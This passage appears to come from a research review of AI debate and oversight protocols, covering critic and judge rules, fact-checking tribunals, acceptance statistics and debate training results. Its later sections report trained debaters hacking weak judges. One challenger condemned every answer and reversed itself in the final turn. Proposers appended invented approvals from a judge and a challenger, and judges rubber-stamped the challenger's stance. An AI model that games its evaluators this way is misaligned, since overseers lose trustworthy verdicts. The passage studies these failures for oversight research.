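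The answer fails if the judges uphold the allegation, and stands if they reject it or if the first model accepted the answer. Marro and colleagues do not treat an answer that stands as proven correct. It has only survived limited scrutiny from these particular critics and judges, and a stronger critic might still find an error.

Their rules also cover the debater who says "92" and refuses to explain. A critic may object that an answer is too obscure to check, for example because it asserts a major step without justification, and the answer fails if the judges agree. A critic may also object that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, and a successful objection of this kind removes the question from the comparison. To discourage bad questions, the model that writes a question must also answer it, and its answer must survive objections from all the other models.

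Under these rules, one specific error is enough to reject an answer. This makes it simple to get from a ruling on a claim to a verdict on the whole answer, and it suits proofs, where people want the reasoning itself. It suits numerical questions less well, because errors can cancel out and leave the final number correct.

A failed answer is guaranteed to contain an error only if the judges never uphold an invalid witness, and a weak judge will sometimes uphold one. When Marro and colleagues tested eight models, the rankings stayed stable when the data were resampled and agreed well with other measures of mathematical ability. The rankings also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the people who settled disputed allegations.

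That last result is encouraging, but a ranking can be correct even when many rulings are wrong, because two models stay in the right order as long as the judge's Youden's J is positive. The rankings also exclude any allegation that the people could not resolve. A training procedure could exclude these too, but then the model would get no feedback on some of the hardest questions.

### Separate rulings on each piece of evidence

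Judges can also rule on pieces of evidence one at a time. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a single judge who reads everything at once. The study used 300 real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. Each claim came with a packet of passages, usually eight, that mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages written for other claims. According to the fact-checkers, the evidence supported 105 of the claims, refuted 105, was insufficient for 45 and was conflicting for 45.

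The single judge read the packet and chose one of these four verdicts. The alternative, which they call a Tribunal, worked as follows:

1. An advocate proposed findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation from the packet. A challenger, who did not see the advocate's reply, looked for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
2. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the passage it cited.
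3. An auditor read the quotations and decided what they established, without knowing who had proposed them or what the proposer thought they showed.
4. The program admitted a finding only if the auditor and the proposer agreed on what it showed and no further rule blocked it. It gave a verdict if the admitted findings justified one, and otherwise the Tribunal abstained.

Pavlíček and colleagues counted an abstention as a verdict of insufficient evidence. They also tested a combination that used the Tribunal's verdict when the Tribunal reached one and the judge's verdict otherwise. The table shows the results when one small model, Qwen3.5 9B, filled every role. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number indicates how much computation each method used.

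| Procedure | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five votes by the same judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Single judge, replaced when the Tribunal decides | 195 | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal alone did worse than the judge because it abstained on 132 claims, and the judge had been right about 63 of them. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge. Combining the two gained three points over the judge alone, but asking the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, gained about as much with a similar amount of computation. Separate roles therefore added little accuracy beyond what the extra computation could provide without them, but they did leave a record of the quotations behind each verdict, which a person could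 inspect.

The auditor had far more influence than the models that proposed findings. Two Tribunals with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims, while two with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes did so on 72% to 75%. Pavlíček and colleagues saw no visible harm even when the challenger was a model that, as a judge, was right about only 99 of the 300 claims. Where a protocol relies on local rulings, the model that makes them may therefore limit the protocol's accuracy more than the challenger does. But the challenger had only eight passages to search, which gave it little chance to show unusual skill. The challenger's skill would probably matter more in a long argument with one well-hidden error.

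A larger auditor did not help. The 27-billion-parameter version of the same model was right about only 156 claims as a single judge, largely because it more often called the evidence insufficient. It was similarly cautious as an auditor. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their instructions with the smaller model, which may have favoured it. They suggest choosing an auditor by how it behaves as a judge on similar evidence, whatever its size.

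Some of the Tribunal's errors resemble those in the fictional-world experiment. In a separate test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. In the packet, a passage about an unrelated story attributed a statement to a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted this passage against the claim, the small auditor agreed, and the Tribunal declared the claim refuted. The Tribunal reached verdicts on 38 of the 300 claims in this test, and the single judge on 43.

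A rigid rule can also block a correct ruling. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy, but the packet contained three figures between 8% and 11%. In one Tribunal, both proposers quoted them and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. The program still blocked the finding because the auditor had described the figures as covering 2017 to 2020 and the claim mentioned no period. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained on this claim, although three of the single judges had judged it correctly.

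Nobody in the Tribunal answered the other side or contested the auditor's decisions, so the study tested local rulings rather than debate. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge in spotting sabotaged research code. Parallel agents that each investigated one narrow possibility did about 0.09 better on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, but the difference was within noise.

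### How many passed checks are enough

If single checks are unreliable, a reviewer can require an answer to pass several. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out how many are needed when a person questions one model and checks the details it supplies. The person can miss a false claim by looking in the wrong place or by carrying out the check badly.

Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does so. A check is certain to expose a false claim only if it would catch the error and the person performs it correctly, which together has a probability of at least c × (1 − q). The probability that a false claim passes is therefore at most

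p = 1 − c × (1 − q).

This assumes the worst about mistakes, namely that a badly performed check always lets a false claim through.

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/p each time the claim passes a check, and rejects the claim if it fails any check. To keep the probability of accepting a false claim at or below δ, the reviewer accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a target of 5%.

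The rule works because the score of a false claim cannot grow on average. Each round, the score is multiplied by 1/p with probability at most p, and otherwise falls to zero. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This remains true even if the model adapts its replies to earlier questions, provided that q and c hold in every round regardless of what happened earlier.

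Suppose each check would expose a false claim half the time and the person performs it correctly 90% of the time. Then p = 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and each pass multiplies the score by about 1.82. After five passes the score is 19.9, just short of 20, so the reviewer needs six.

Additional checks make a true claim more likely to be rejected, because each check is another chance for a mistake. Even if the model always replies adequately, a reviewer who performs each check correctly 90% of the time gets all six right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The method therefore guarantees only a 53% chance that the reviewer accepts a true claim, although the actual chance could be higher if some mistakes still let true claims through. If the reviewer performed each check correctly 98% of the time, five checks would be enough and the guarantee would rise to 90%.

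Several small checks can still be better than one large one. In the paper's example, a person must verify the product of two matrices with a fixed amount of effort. Multiplying the matrices again would expose any error, but the person does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, which could let through 6.2% of wrong products. The alternative is five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half of the time when done correctly. If the person performs each test correctly about 99% of the time, the five tests together let through at most 3.3% of wrong products and accept at least 91.1% of correct ones. The paper assumed these reliabilities and did not measure them in people.

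Random checks become impractical when an error could be in many places. Suppose a conference schedule must satisfy 100 requirements and the reviewer picks one at random each time. If one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it, so q is 0.99. With c at 0.9, p is 0.991, and the reviewer needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target. The guarantee for a correct schedule is then practically zero.

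The main attraction of contested claims is that a challenger who can point to the failed requirement would save nearly all of this work. But the challenger's objections do not count as repeated checks in the formula. A challenger who misses the error once may well miss it again, so the same value of q no longer holds. The paper therefore lets some questions depend on the dialogue and reserves a fixed share for random checks. Reserving half of the rounds for random checks would preserve the guarantee for the schedule but roughly double the number of passes needed.

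The same problem arises when a judge rules on one claim several times, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues saw this with the small judge they tested.

The paper also includes simulations in which a second model, acting as verifier, could accept an answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered graduate-level science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers and 7 of 47 wrong ones without any revision, for a Youden's J of 0.52. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 24 of 96 correct answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones, for a J of −0.07, which is no better than accepting or rejecting at random.

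A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, reached a J of 0.37 on the harder set. None of these verifiers followed the scoring rule or used checks with known error rates, so the results do not test the theorem, but they show that a model can be a useful checker on one set of questions and worthless on another.

### Reopening the judge's rulings

The rule-then-contest design also requires deciding whether to reopen a ruling. Suppose a judge rules on 100 claims and gets 80 right. The judge then reviews each contested ruling, which corrects 60% of the wrong ones but overturns 30% of the right ones. The table shows how the result depends on which rulings the challenger contests. Its last column gives the probability that ten rulings are all right, assuming that errors are independent and equally likely on every claim.

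| Rulings contested | Wrong rulings corrected | Right rulings overturned | Final accuracy | Ten rulings all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80% | 10.7% |
| The 20 wrong ones | 12 | 0 | 92% | 43% |
| The 20 wrong ones and 20 right ones | 12 | 6 | 86% | 22% |
| 40 chosen at random | 4.8 | 9.6 | 75.2% | 5.8% |
| All 100 | 12 | 24 | 68% | 2.1% |

The judge reconsiders equally well in every row. It is twice as likely to correct a wrong ruling as to overturn a right one, so contesting helps in this example only if more than a third of the contested rulings are wrong. In the third row, half of the contested rulings are wrong, so accuracy rises. If the challenger contests everything, only a fifth are wrong and accuracy falls.

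More rounds do not solve this. If the judge reconsidered all 100 claims again at the same rates, accuracy would fall from 68% to 66.8%, and further rounds would bring it closer to two thirds. It would approach two thirds even if every initial ruling had been right. A protocol therefore needs both a limit on how often a challenger can reopen a ruling and a challenger who can tell which rulings are likely to be wrong.

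Real rates can be more favourable than these. If people changed their answers as often as they did in the October 2026 debates, reopening would improve accuracy when at least a quarter of the contested rulings were wrong. The Tribunal's verdicts replaced some of the single judge's. In the version with one small model, it corrected 16 of the judge's 114 wrong verdicts and overturned 7 of the 186 right ones. At those rates, replacement helps any judge whose accuracy is below about 79%. This judge's was 62%, but a better judge might have lost accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues also read the Tribunal's three corrections in an earlier comparison, which used evidence from the web, and found that two depended on faulty reasoning.

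The last column of the table matters most if one false claim is enough to reject an answer. Contesting 20 wrong and 20 right rulings raises accuracy by six points and doubles the chance that a sound ten-claim answer survives, but only to 22%. Even if the challenger contested only wrong rulings, the judge would still reject more than half of sound answers. A less strict rule could ignore mistakes about claims that the answer does not need. The judge would then also have to decide which claims the answer needs, and both the Tribunal and the small judge in the fictional-world experiment made mistakes about relevance.

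## Whether the challenger must object or may agree

Reopening rulings does more harm than good when the challenger contests too many correct ones. A challenger can be selective only if it is allowed to agree. If it is assigned to object, it has to object to every answer, as in the debates where Kenton and colleagues let one debater choose its answer and always made the other oppose it.

### What each rule rewards

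Suppose the challenger gains a point when the judge finds its stance right and loses one when the judge finds it wrong. If the judge always decides correctly, the points are:

| Rule and stance | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Must object | −1 | +1 |
| Free to choose, objects | −1 | +1 |
| Free to choose, agrees | +1 | −1 |

When the answer is right, a challenger that must object can gain a point only by misleading the judge. A challenger that may agree can gain the point by agreeing, so it does best to agree whenever it thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong.

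When a challenger should agree depends on how many points each outcome earns or loses. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and his co-authors describe a rule they want to use in training, under which debaters earn nothing for agreeing on a right answer and both lose points for agreeing on a wrong one. If every gain and loss is one point, a challenger should agree only when it is more than two-thirds sure that the answer is right. At 60%, it should object, even though the answer is probably correct.

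In practice the points depend on the judge's decision, which may be wrong. Under the rule in the table, a free challenger and a proposer both gain if they persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer. The training rule removes that gain, but a challenger facing a gullible judge would still lose less by agreeing than by objecting.

The two rules also give the judge different evidence. When the challenger must object, the fact that it objected gives the judge no information about whether the answer is right, because it would have objected to any answer. If 70% of all answers are right, 70% of the answers the challenger objects to are right too. The judge can learn only from the content of the objection, such as a counterexample that the judge can check.

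When the challenger may agree, its objection is evidence that the answer is wrong even before the judge reads its reasons, because a competent challenger objects more often to wrong answers. For the same reason, its agreement is evidence that the answer is right. This gives the judge a reason to defer to the challenger. A judge who cannot solve the problem may do fairly well that way, but its verdicts are then only as accurate as the challenger's opinion.

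### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published the main experiments that let the challenger choose its stance. One copy of a strong model answered a problem. A second copy examined the answer and decided whether it agreed, and could not change its stance afterwards. The two copies then gave two rounds of speeches, writing simultaneously in each round.

The judge was a weaker model from the same family. It gave one verdict on the answer and another on the challenger's stance, and it could find both debaters right or both wrong. In the programming tasks, the judge had to trace the program on at least one example. It could call a program incorrect only if it found a specific input on which the program failed, and it was told to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. In the logic tasks, it had to work out the correct grid, or at least eight facts about it, before using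 anything from the debate. The judge always ruled on the whole answer, so these experiments test the free stance but not rulings on single claims.

The programming tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+, which uses hidden tests to check whether a program is correct. The logic tasks were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how often the proposer's answer was right after the challenger took a stance. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

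| Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Task | Answer right if challenger agreed | Answer right if challenger objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Logic | 88% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Logic | 74% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Code | 91% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Code | 79% | 17% |
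| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Code | 81% | 33% |

In most pairs, an objection was strong evidence that an answer was wrong, while agreement was weaker evidence that it was right. About a quarter of the answers Opus 4.6 agreed with were wrong. The challengers rarely objected to right answers, least of all on the logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a challenger can easily invent a plausible but mistaken trace of a program, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

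### Which judges gained

The June 2026 rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?* added three sets of olympiad mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in all eight comparisons. "Opening critique" means that the judge saw the answer, the challenger's initial stance and any reasons the challenger gave for it, but none of the later speeches.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Opening critique | Full debate |
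|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
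| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the May paper, debate beat consultancy for the first three pairs, by 14.0 points for Gemini, 15.7 for Opus and 14.0 for the larger Qwen pair. For the other two pairs the difference was close to zero, and the samples were large enough that a gain of more than about five points is unlikely.

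Most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances, and false rejections hardly changed. Opus 4.5 accepted about 70% of the wrong answers after consultancy and still accepted about 47% after debate. The share fell from 49% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 61% to 33% for Qwen3.5-35B.

Debate's mathematics results look better against consultancy than against the judge's verdicts on the answer alone. The gpt-oss pair gained 6.4 points over consultancy, but only because consultancy had made the judge worse. Its judge scored about 0.75 both after a debate and after seeing only the answer. The small Qwen judge did worse after a full debate than after seeing only the answer. The larger Qwen pair was the only one of the three to do better with debate than with the answer alone.

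The May paper left out mathematics because flawed reasoning often led to a correct final answer. The later results still have this weakness because the judge decides only on the final answer.

In the comments, Julian Michael objected that macro-F1 can favour debate just because consultancy makes the judge accept more answers. The researchers replied with balanced accuracy figures, which put debate's advantage over consultancy at 14.0 points for Gemini, 13.1 for Opus and 14.3 for the larger Qwen pair on code, so the original gains hold up. In mathematics, the same Qwen pair gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 6.3 of balanced accuracy and 2.5 of plain accuracy. Michael's objection therefore applies to the size of the mathematics gain, though all three measures show an improvement.

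The gain on code also depended on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own tests. When they removed these instructions, Qwen3.5-35B judged better than before in the condition without a challenger, and debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. In the transcripts they examined, the original instructions seemed to lead the judge to invent faults in correct programs. When Qwen3.5-122B also served as the judge, the advantage shrank to 3.3 points with the original instructions and 1.9 with the simpler ones, and the 1.9-point advantage could be due to chance.

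Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain on code. Two independent consultants, each defending its own answer, did not reliably help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse. The logic puzzle experiments did not include this control.

### Checking or copying

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the challenger is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the challenger's claims rather than summarising them as testimony.

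The next table shows a test of both conditions on the five pairs from May. The challenger's advantage is its macro-F1 (calculated from the published percentages) minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the answer. The judge's gain is how much the judge improves when it also sees the opening critique. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

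| Debaters / judge | Challenger's advantage | Judge's gain | Checked, answer alone | Checked, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +0.19 | +0.19 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +0.18 | +0.18 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +0.12 | +0.14 | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.01 | +0.02 | 61% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | −0.06 | −0.02 | 67% | 16% |

The first condition fits the results well. It is a better explanation than the more obvious one, that models check answers better than they produce them, because that was true of the debaters in all five pairs, including the two that gained nothing.

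The evidence for the second condition is weaker. The judges that gained nearly always did their own checking, while the other two did much less of it once a challenger had spoken. But both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so five pairs cannot show whether the second condition matters on its own. The evidence also relies on Claude Opus's classifications of the transcripts, which no person had checked.

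Another difficulty, shown in the second and third columns, is that the three successful judges gained almost exactly the challenger's advantage, although Opus 4.5 gained slightly more. A judge that copied the challenger's stance without reading its argument would gain exactly that advantage, so the judges' checking, even if genuine, added little. In every test with other judges or instructions, the larger Qwen pair scored between 0.83 and 0.85 after a full debate, also close to the challenger's own 0.86.

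By June the researchers had themselves moved towards this explanation. The updated *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the recall of Qwen3.5-35B was 0.875 when the challenger was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B the figures were 0.903 and 0.564, and for Qwen3-4B 0.775 and 0.522. The researchers call the judge's behaviour "likely just rubber stamping", even though they had told the judge to check for itself. The questions that a challenger gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could assign the challenger's stance at random on the same questions and see how often the judge followed it.

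This clearly differs from the May paper, which presented the successful judges as verifiers. The mathematics results also complicate the earlier division of model pairs into those that benefit from debate and those that do not, since debate beat consultancy with the gpt-oss pair in mathematics but not in code.

Even a judge who checks carefully may check the wrong thing. In at least 89% of the false acceptances on logic puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and tested the grid against it without checking whether the rule was right. Challengers who wrongly agreed usually made the same mistake. On code, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B mostly repeated a debater's claim and treated that as a check. A free challenger who adopts the proposer's framing therefore misses the error and, by agreeing, gives the judge another reason to accept it.

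### Three debates in detail

Elasky and colleagues print several debates in full, and these differ in important ways from the short summaries in the same paper.

In one success, the program had to take two numbers, n and s, and build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if that is impossible. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the total is at least 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected a total as too small only if it was below n. Given three nodes and a total of 3, it should have printed "No", but it printed a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5.

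Qwen3.5-35B accepted this program when it saw only the answer. After the debate, it tried the case of three nodes and a total of 3, traced the program and correctly rejected it. According to the summary, the challenger raised an objection based on the lower bound, but in the transcript the challenger agreed with the program throughout.

The challenger discovered the bound while preparing its first speech and realised that the program might be wrong. But its instructions required it to keep defending the stance it had freely chosen, so it argued that the program was correct. In its next speech, the proposer answered doubts that the challenger had expressed only in its preparatory reasoning, so the other participants could apparently read that reasoning. The judge may have found the bound there, but it reached the right verdict only by overruling the challenger.

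The second success was on a logic puzzle. The challenger, Opus 4.6, noticed that the proposer's grid contained two copies of the input, but dismissed the problem and agreed with the answer. The judge, Opus 4.5, went back to the worked examples, found only one copy in each, and rejected the grid. In both successes, the challenger's reasoning contained a useful lead but its stance was wrong, so a judge that copied the stance would have failed.

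The failure involved the gpt-oss pair. The program had to calculate how many grid points one must block to separate the points within distance n of the origin from those further away. The proposer's program printed 1 if n was 0, and otherwise four times the smallest power of two at least as large as n. The challenger's opening stance was just the word "DISAGREE". It later claimed that the program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge replied that the program handled that case, and accepted the program.

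The program in the transcript includes the special case for n = 0, so the judge was right about the contested claim, and the summary is wrong that the judge imagined the special case. The program's error first appears at n = 4, where it prints 16 although at least 20 points must be blocked. The challenger was right that the program was faulty but gave the wrong reason, and the judge treated the failed objection as proof that the program worked. Under a single-claim protocol, the judge would also have ruled correctly on the claim and then wrongly accepted the program.

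The one-word opening also makes gpt-oss-20B's low rate of checking harder to interpret. If many of its challengers also opened without giving an argument, the judge often had none to check, though it could still have traced the program.

### How much the opening critique supplies

In the three pairs that gained in May, the opening critique produced all or nearly all of the gain. Adding the later speeches changed macro-F1 by about one point in either direction, well within chance variation. The judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 99% of questions for Gemini, 94% for Opus and 96% for the larger Qwen pair. For that Qwen pair, stopping after the critique also cut the text the models had to process from about 60,000 tokens per question to 31,000.

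Later speeches led the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, to accept 104 programs that it would otherwise have rejected and to reject 28 that it would otherwise have accepted. These changes did not make it more accurate overall.

These results come from models not trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a rebuttal by the proposer helped more when the judge was weaker. Training with a weakened judge and a rebuttal produced nearly the same proposer accuracy as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Later speeches may therefore help more in training than in debates between untrained models.

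### The group's earlier null result

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found almost no benefit from debate. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as the judge, on programming problems and on puzzles from an earlier version of ARC-AGI. In 16 comparisons with consultancy, debate did worse in 11, tied in four and did better in one. Judges who saw only the proposed answers usually did at least as well as judges who also read the speeches.

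Elasky and Nakasako got their worst results from debates between two proposers, each defending its own answer. On programming problems with the GPT-5 models, the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers after such a debate, 39% after hearing two consultants and 30% after seeing the answers alone. When both answers were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. They thought the judge saw two confident models answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

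Participants could choose their positions in this study too, so that freedom does not explain why the later results were better. The two-proposer format explains part of the difference, because neither debater had to decide whether the other's answer was correct. Elasky and colleagues replaced this format with a proposer and a challenger. They also used stronger models and different tasks, and measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy.

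They now attribute February's high rate of false acceptances mainly to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the programming problems. When they reviewed the original collection again, they changed the instructions or tests of 768 of its 1,140 problems. Such faults could make a judge look wrong for accepting a program that followed the instructions.

Faulty programming tests cannot explain the results on the puzzles. With one proposer and a challenger, the GPT-5 judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. When the researchers generated four versions of each speech and kept the highest-scoring one, the judge was right 80.1% of the time after debate and 75.0% after consultancy. Better arguments apparently helped debate more than consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako did not report whether their challengers classified answers better than their judges, so their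 results cannot confirm the condition proposed in May.

### One model family at a time

Each judge in the May and June experiments came from the same model family as its debaters. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* pointed out that this could affect the results in either direction. A judge may understand arguments from a related model more easily, but a related challenger may overlook the same errors as the judge. The researchers thought the second effect was more likely and promised to test other combinations within days. The June update acknowledges the problem but contains no results from mixed families.

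The October 2026 comparison of people and models did mix model families, though it assigned the debaters' stances. As a judge, GPT-5.2 benefited from debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not, so judges from other families can benefit from Claude's arguments. The difference between the two judges may not be due to family, because they also differed in ability and in how often they were right before the debate.

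### When both sides agree

Other protocols let both models change their answers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models start with different answers to a hard question, look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and may adopt each other's answer. The judge chose the correct answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the models had to defend their first answers. On every question, at least one model started with the right answer. The models that could switch were also told to cooperate, so the freedom to switch may account for only part of the difference.

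The paper's theory assumes that the judge will almost always accept an answer both models agree on. The result then depends mostly on the models, so a weak judge does little damage. But the judge also offers little protection when both models settle on the wrong answer, a situation the paper calls an agreement trap. The theory doesn't cover models that deliberately mislead the judge.

This problem is more serious in a single-claim protocol, because an answer stands without a ruling if the challenger contests nothing. In the ten-claim example, the free challenger overlooked a tenth of the flawed answers, but the challengers in the May experiments agreed with 22% to 53% of the wrong ones. Under a single-claim rule, every wrong answer they agreed with would have passed, including the two that the judges caught by overruling the challenger.

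A protocol could reduce this risk by having the judge check a random sample of the answers the challenger accepts. It could also require every challenger to give its strongest objection and, separately, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The judge would then always have a claim to check, and the challenger would not have to pretend that the answer was wrong. None of these experiments tested either arrangement.

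## What happens when debaters are optimised to win over the judge

Elasky and colleagues told their challengers how to behave but did not train them to win, and training can change a debater's behaviour a great deal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, and each update makes the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely. When the judge's verdict is the reward, the updates strengthen anything that wins verdicts, whether that is a correct answer or a confident tone that this judge happens to trust. A debater is hacking the judge when it wins by means that do not depend on its answer being correct. If an untrained model uses such a trick once in a thousand debates, a test will probably miss it, but after training the model may use it in nearly every debate.

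Training can also move judge accuracy and proposer accuracy in opposite directions, because the proposer learns from how much more reward a correct answer earns on average than an incorrect one (Youden's J), regardless of the share of verdicts the judge gets right. In the invented example below, 80% of the answers are correct and each accepted answer earns one point.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Extra reward for a correct answer |
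|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 84% | 0.50 |
| The challenger has learned to discredit every answer | 30% | 5% | 43% | 0.25 |
| A proposer without a challenger has learned to make every answer convincing | 99% | 97% | 80% | 0.02 |

In the second row, the judge is wrong more than half the time, but the proposer can keep improving, probably more slowly. In the last row, the judge is right 80% of the time, but the proposer has almost no incentive to answer correctly.

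### A challenger that gains only from rejections

Something like the second row happened in 2026, when researchers trained debaters with a protocol they call Propose-Critique-Decide. A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, a challenger criticised the answer, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. The short version ended with the critique, while the long version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the challenger. Qwen3-30B played both debating roles, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used collection.

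The researchers compared debate with two ways of training the proposer alone. They expected consultancy, which rewards the proposer according to the judge's verdict, to do worst, and training on the true answers to do best. The proposer's accuracy on unseen problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than consultancy but worse than training on the true answers. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, all four methods gave similar results, because that judge made almost no mistakes at the start and so left little for a challenger to correct.

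Meanwhile, the Llama judge's accuracy in the long version fell sharply after the first 50 updates, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The challenger had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example by calling it incomplete or not a proper proof. In the long version, it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer with no objection to rebut, and then declare the solution incorrect in the final turn. False rejections also increased with the stronger judge, but more slowly and by less.

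The researchers blame the rules, under which the challenger gained only when the judge rejected the solution and always spoke last. The challenger therefore had no reason to be honest about a correct solution. Neither problem depends on the particular models, so the researchers expect others to learn similar behaviour under these rules. They suggest a large penalty for the challenger if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. The penalty would depend on the judge recognising spurious objections, which the Llama judge failed to do. Simultaneous statements would prevent the late reversal, but the challenger would still be rewarded for every rejection. The researchers do not know whether such changes would make the protocol robust or only lead to subtler failures.

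These results come from a single random seed, so another run could differ, although the researchers say their other experiments showed similar patterns. They also put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy, and did not include a run with an untrained challenger. Each turn was limited to 768 tokens. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that the model could already solve most of these problems, and suggests that the researchers had to weaken it with this limit to leave room for improvement. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from learning to solve problems in fewer tokens.

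### A judge that stayed reliable for longer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, reports a more encouraging result, although its challenger also gained only from rejections and, in the main version, spoke last. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the challenger's was the remaining share.

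With a challenger, the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer than without one. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, probably contributed. In early runs without a limit, the challenger's critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. However, a word limit can prevent a challenger from explaining a subtle error properly. The researchers now think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters. Their judge was also more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. In both studies, then, the challenger had an incentive to hack the judge, but how easily it could do so differed.

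In the runs without a challenger, the judge accepted the trained proposer's wrong answer to a problem about typing letters. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already or may receive it later in the afternoon. After its solution, the proposer added invented comments in which the judge and a challenger both approved of the reasoning, although no challenger was present.

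Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

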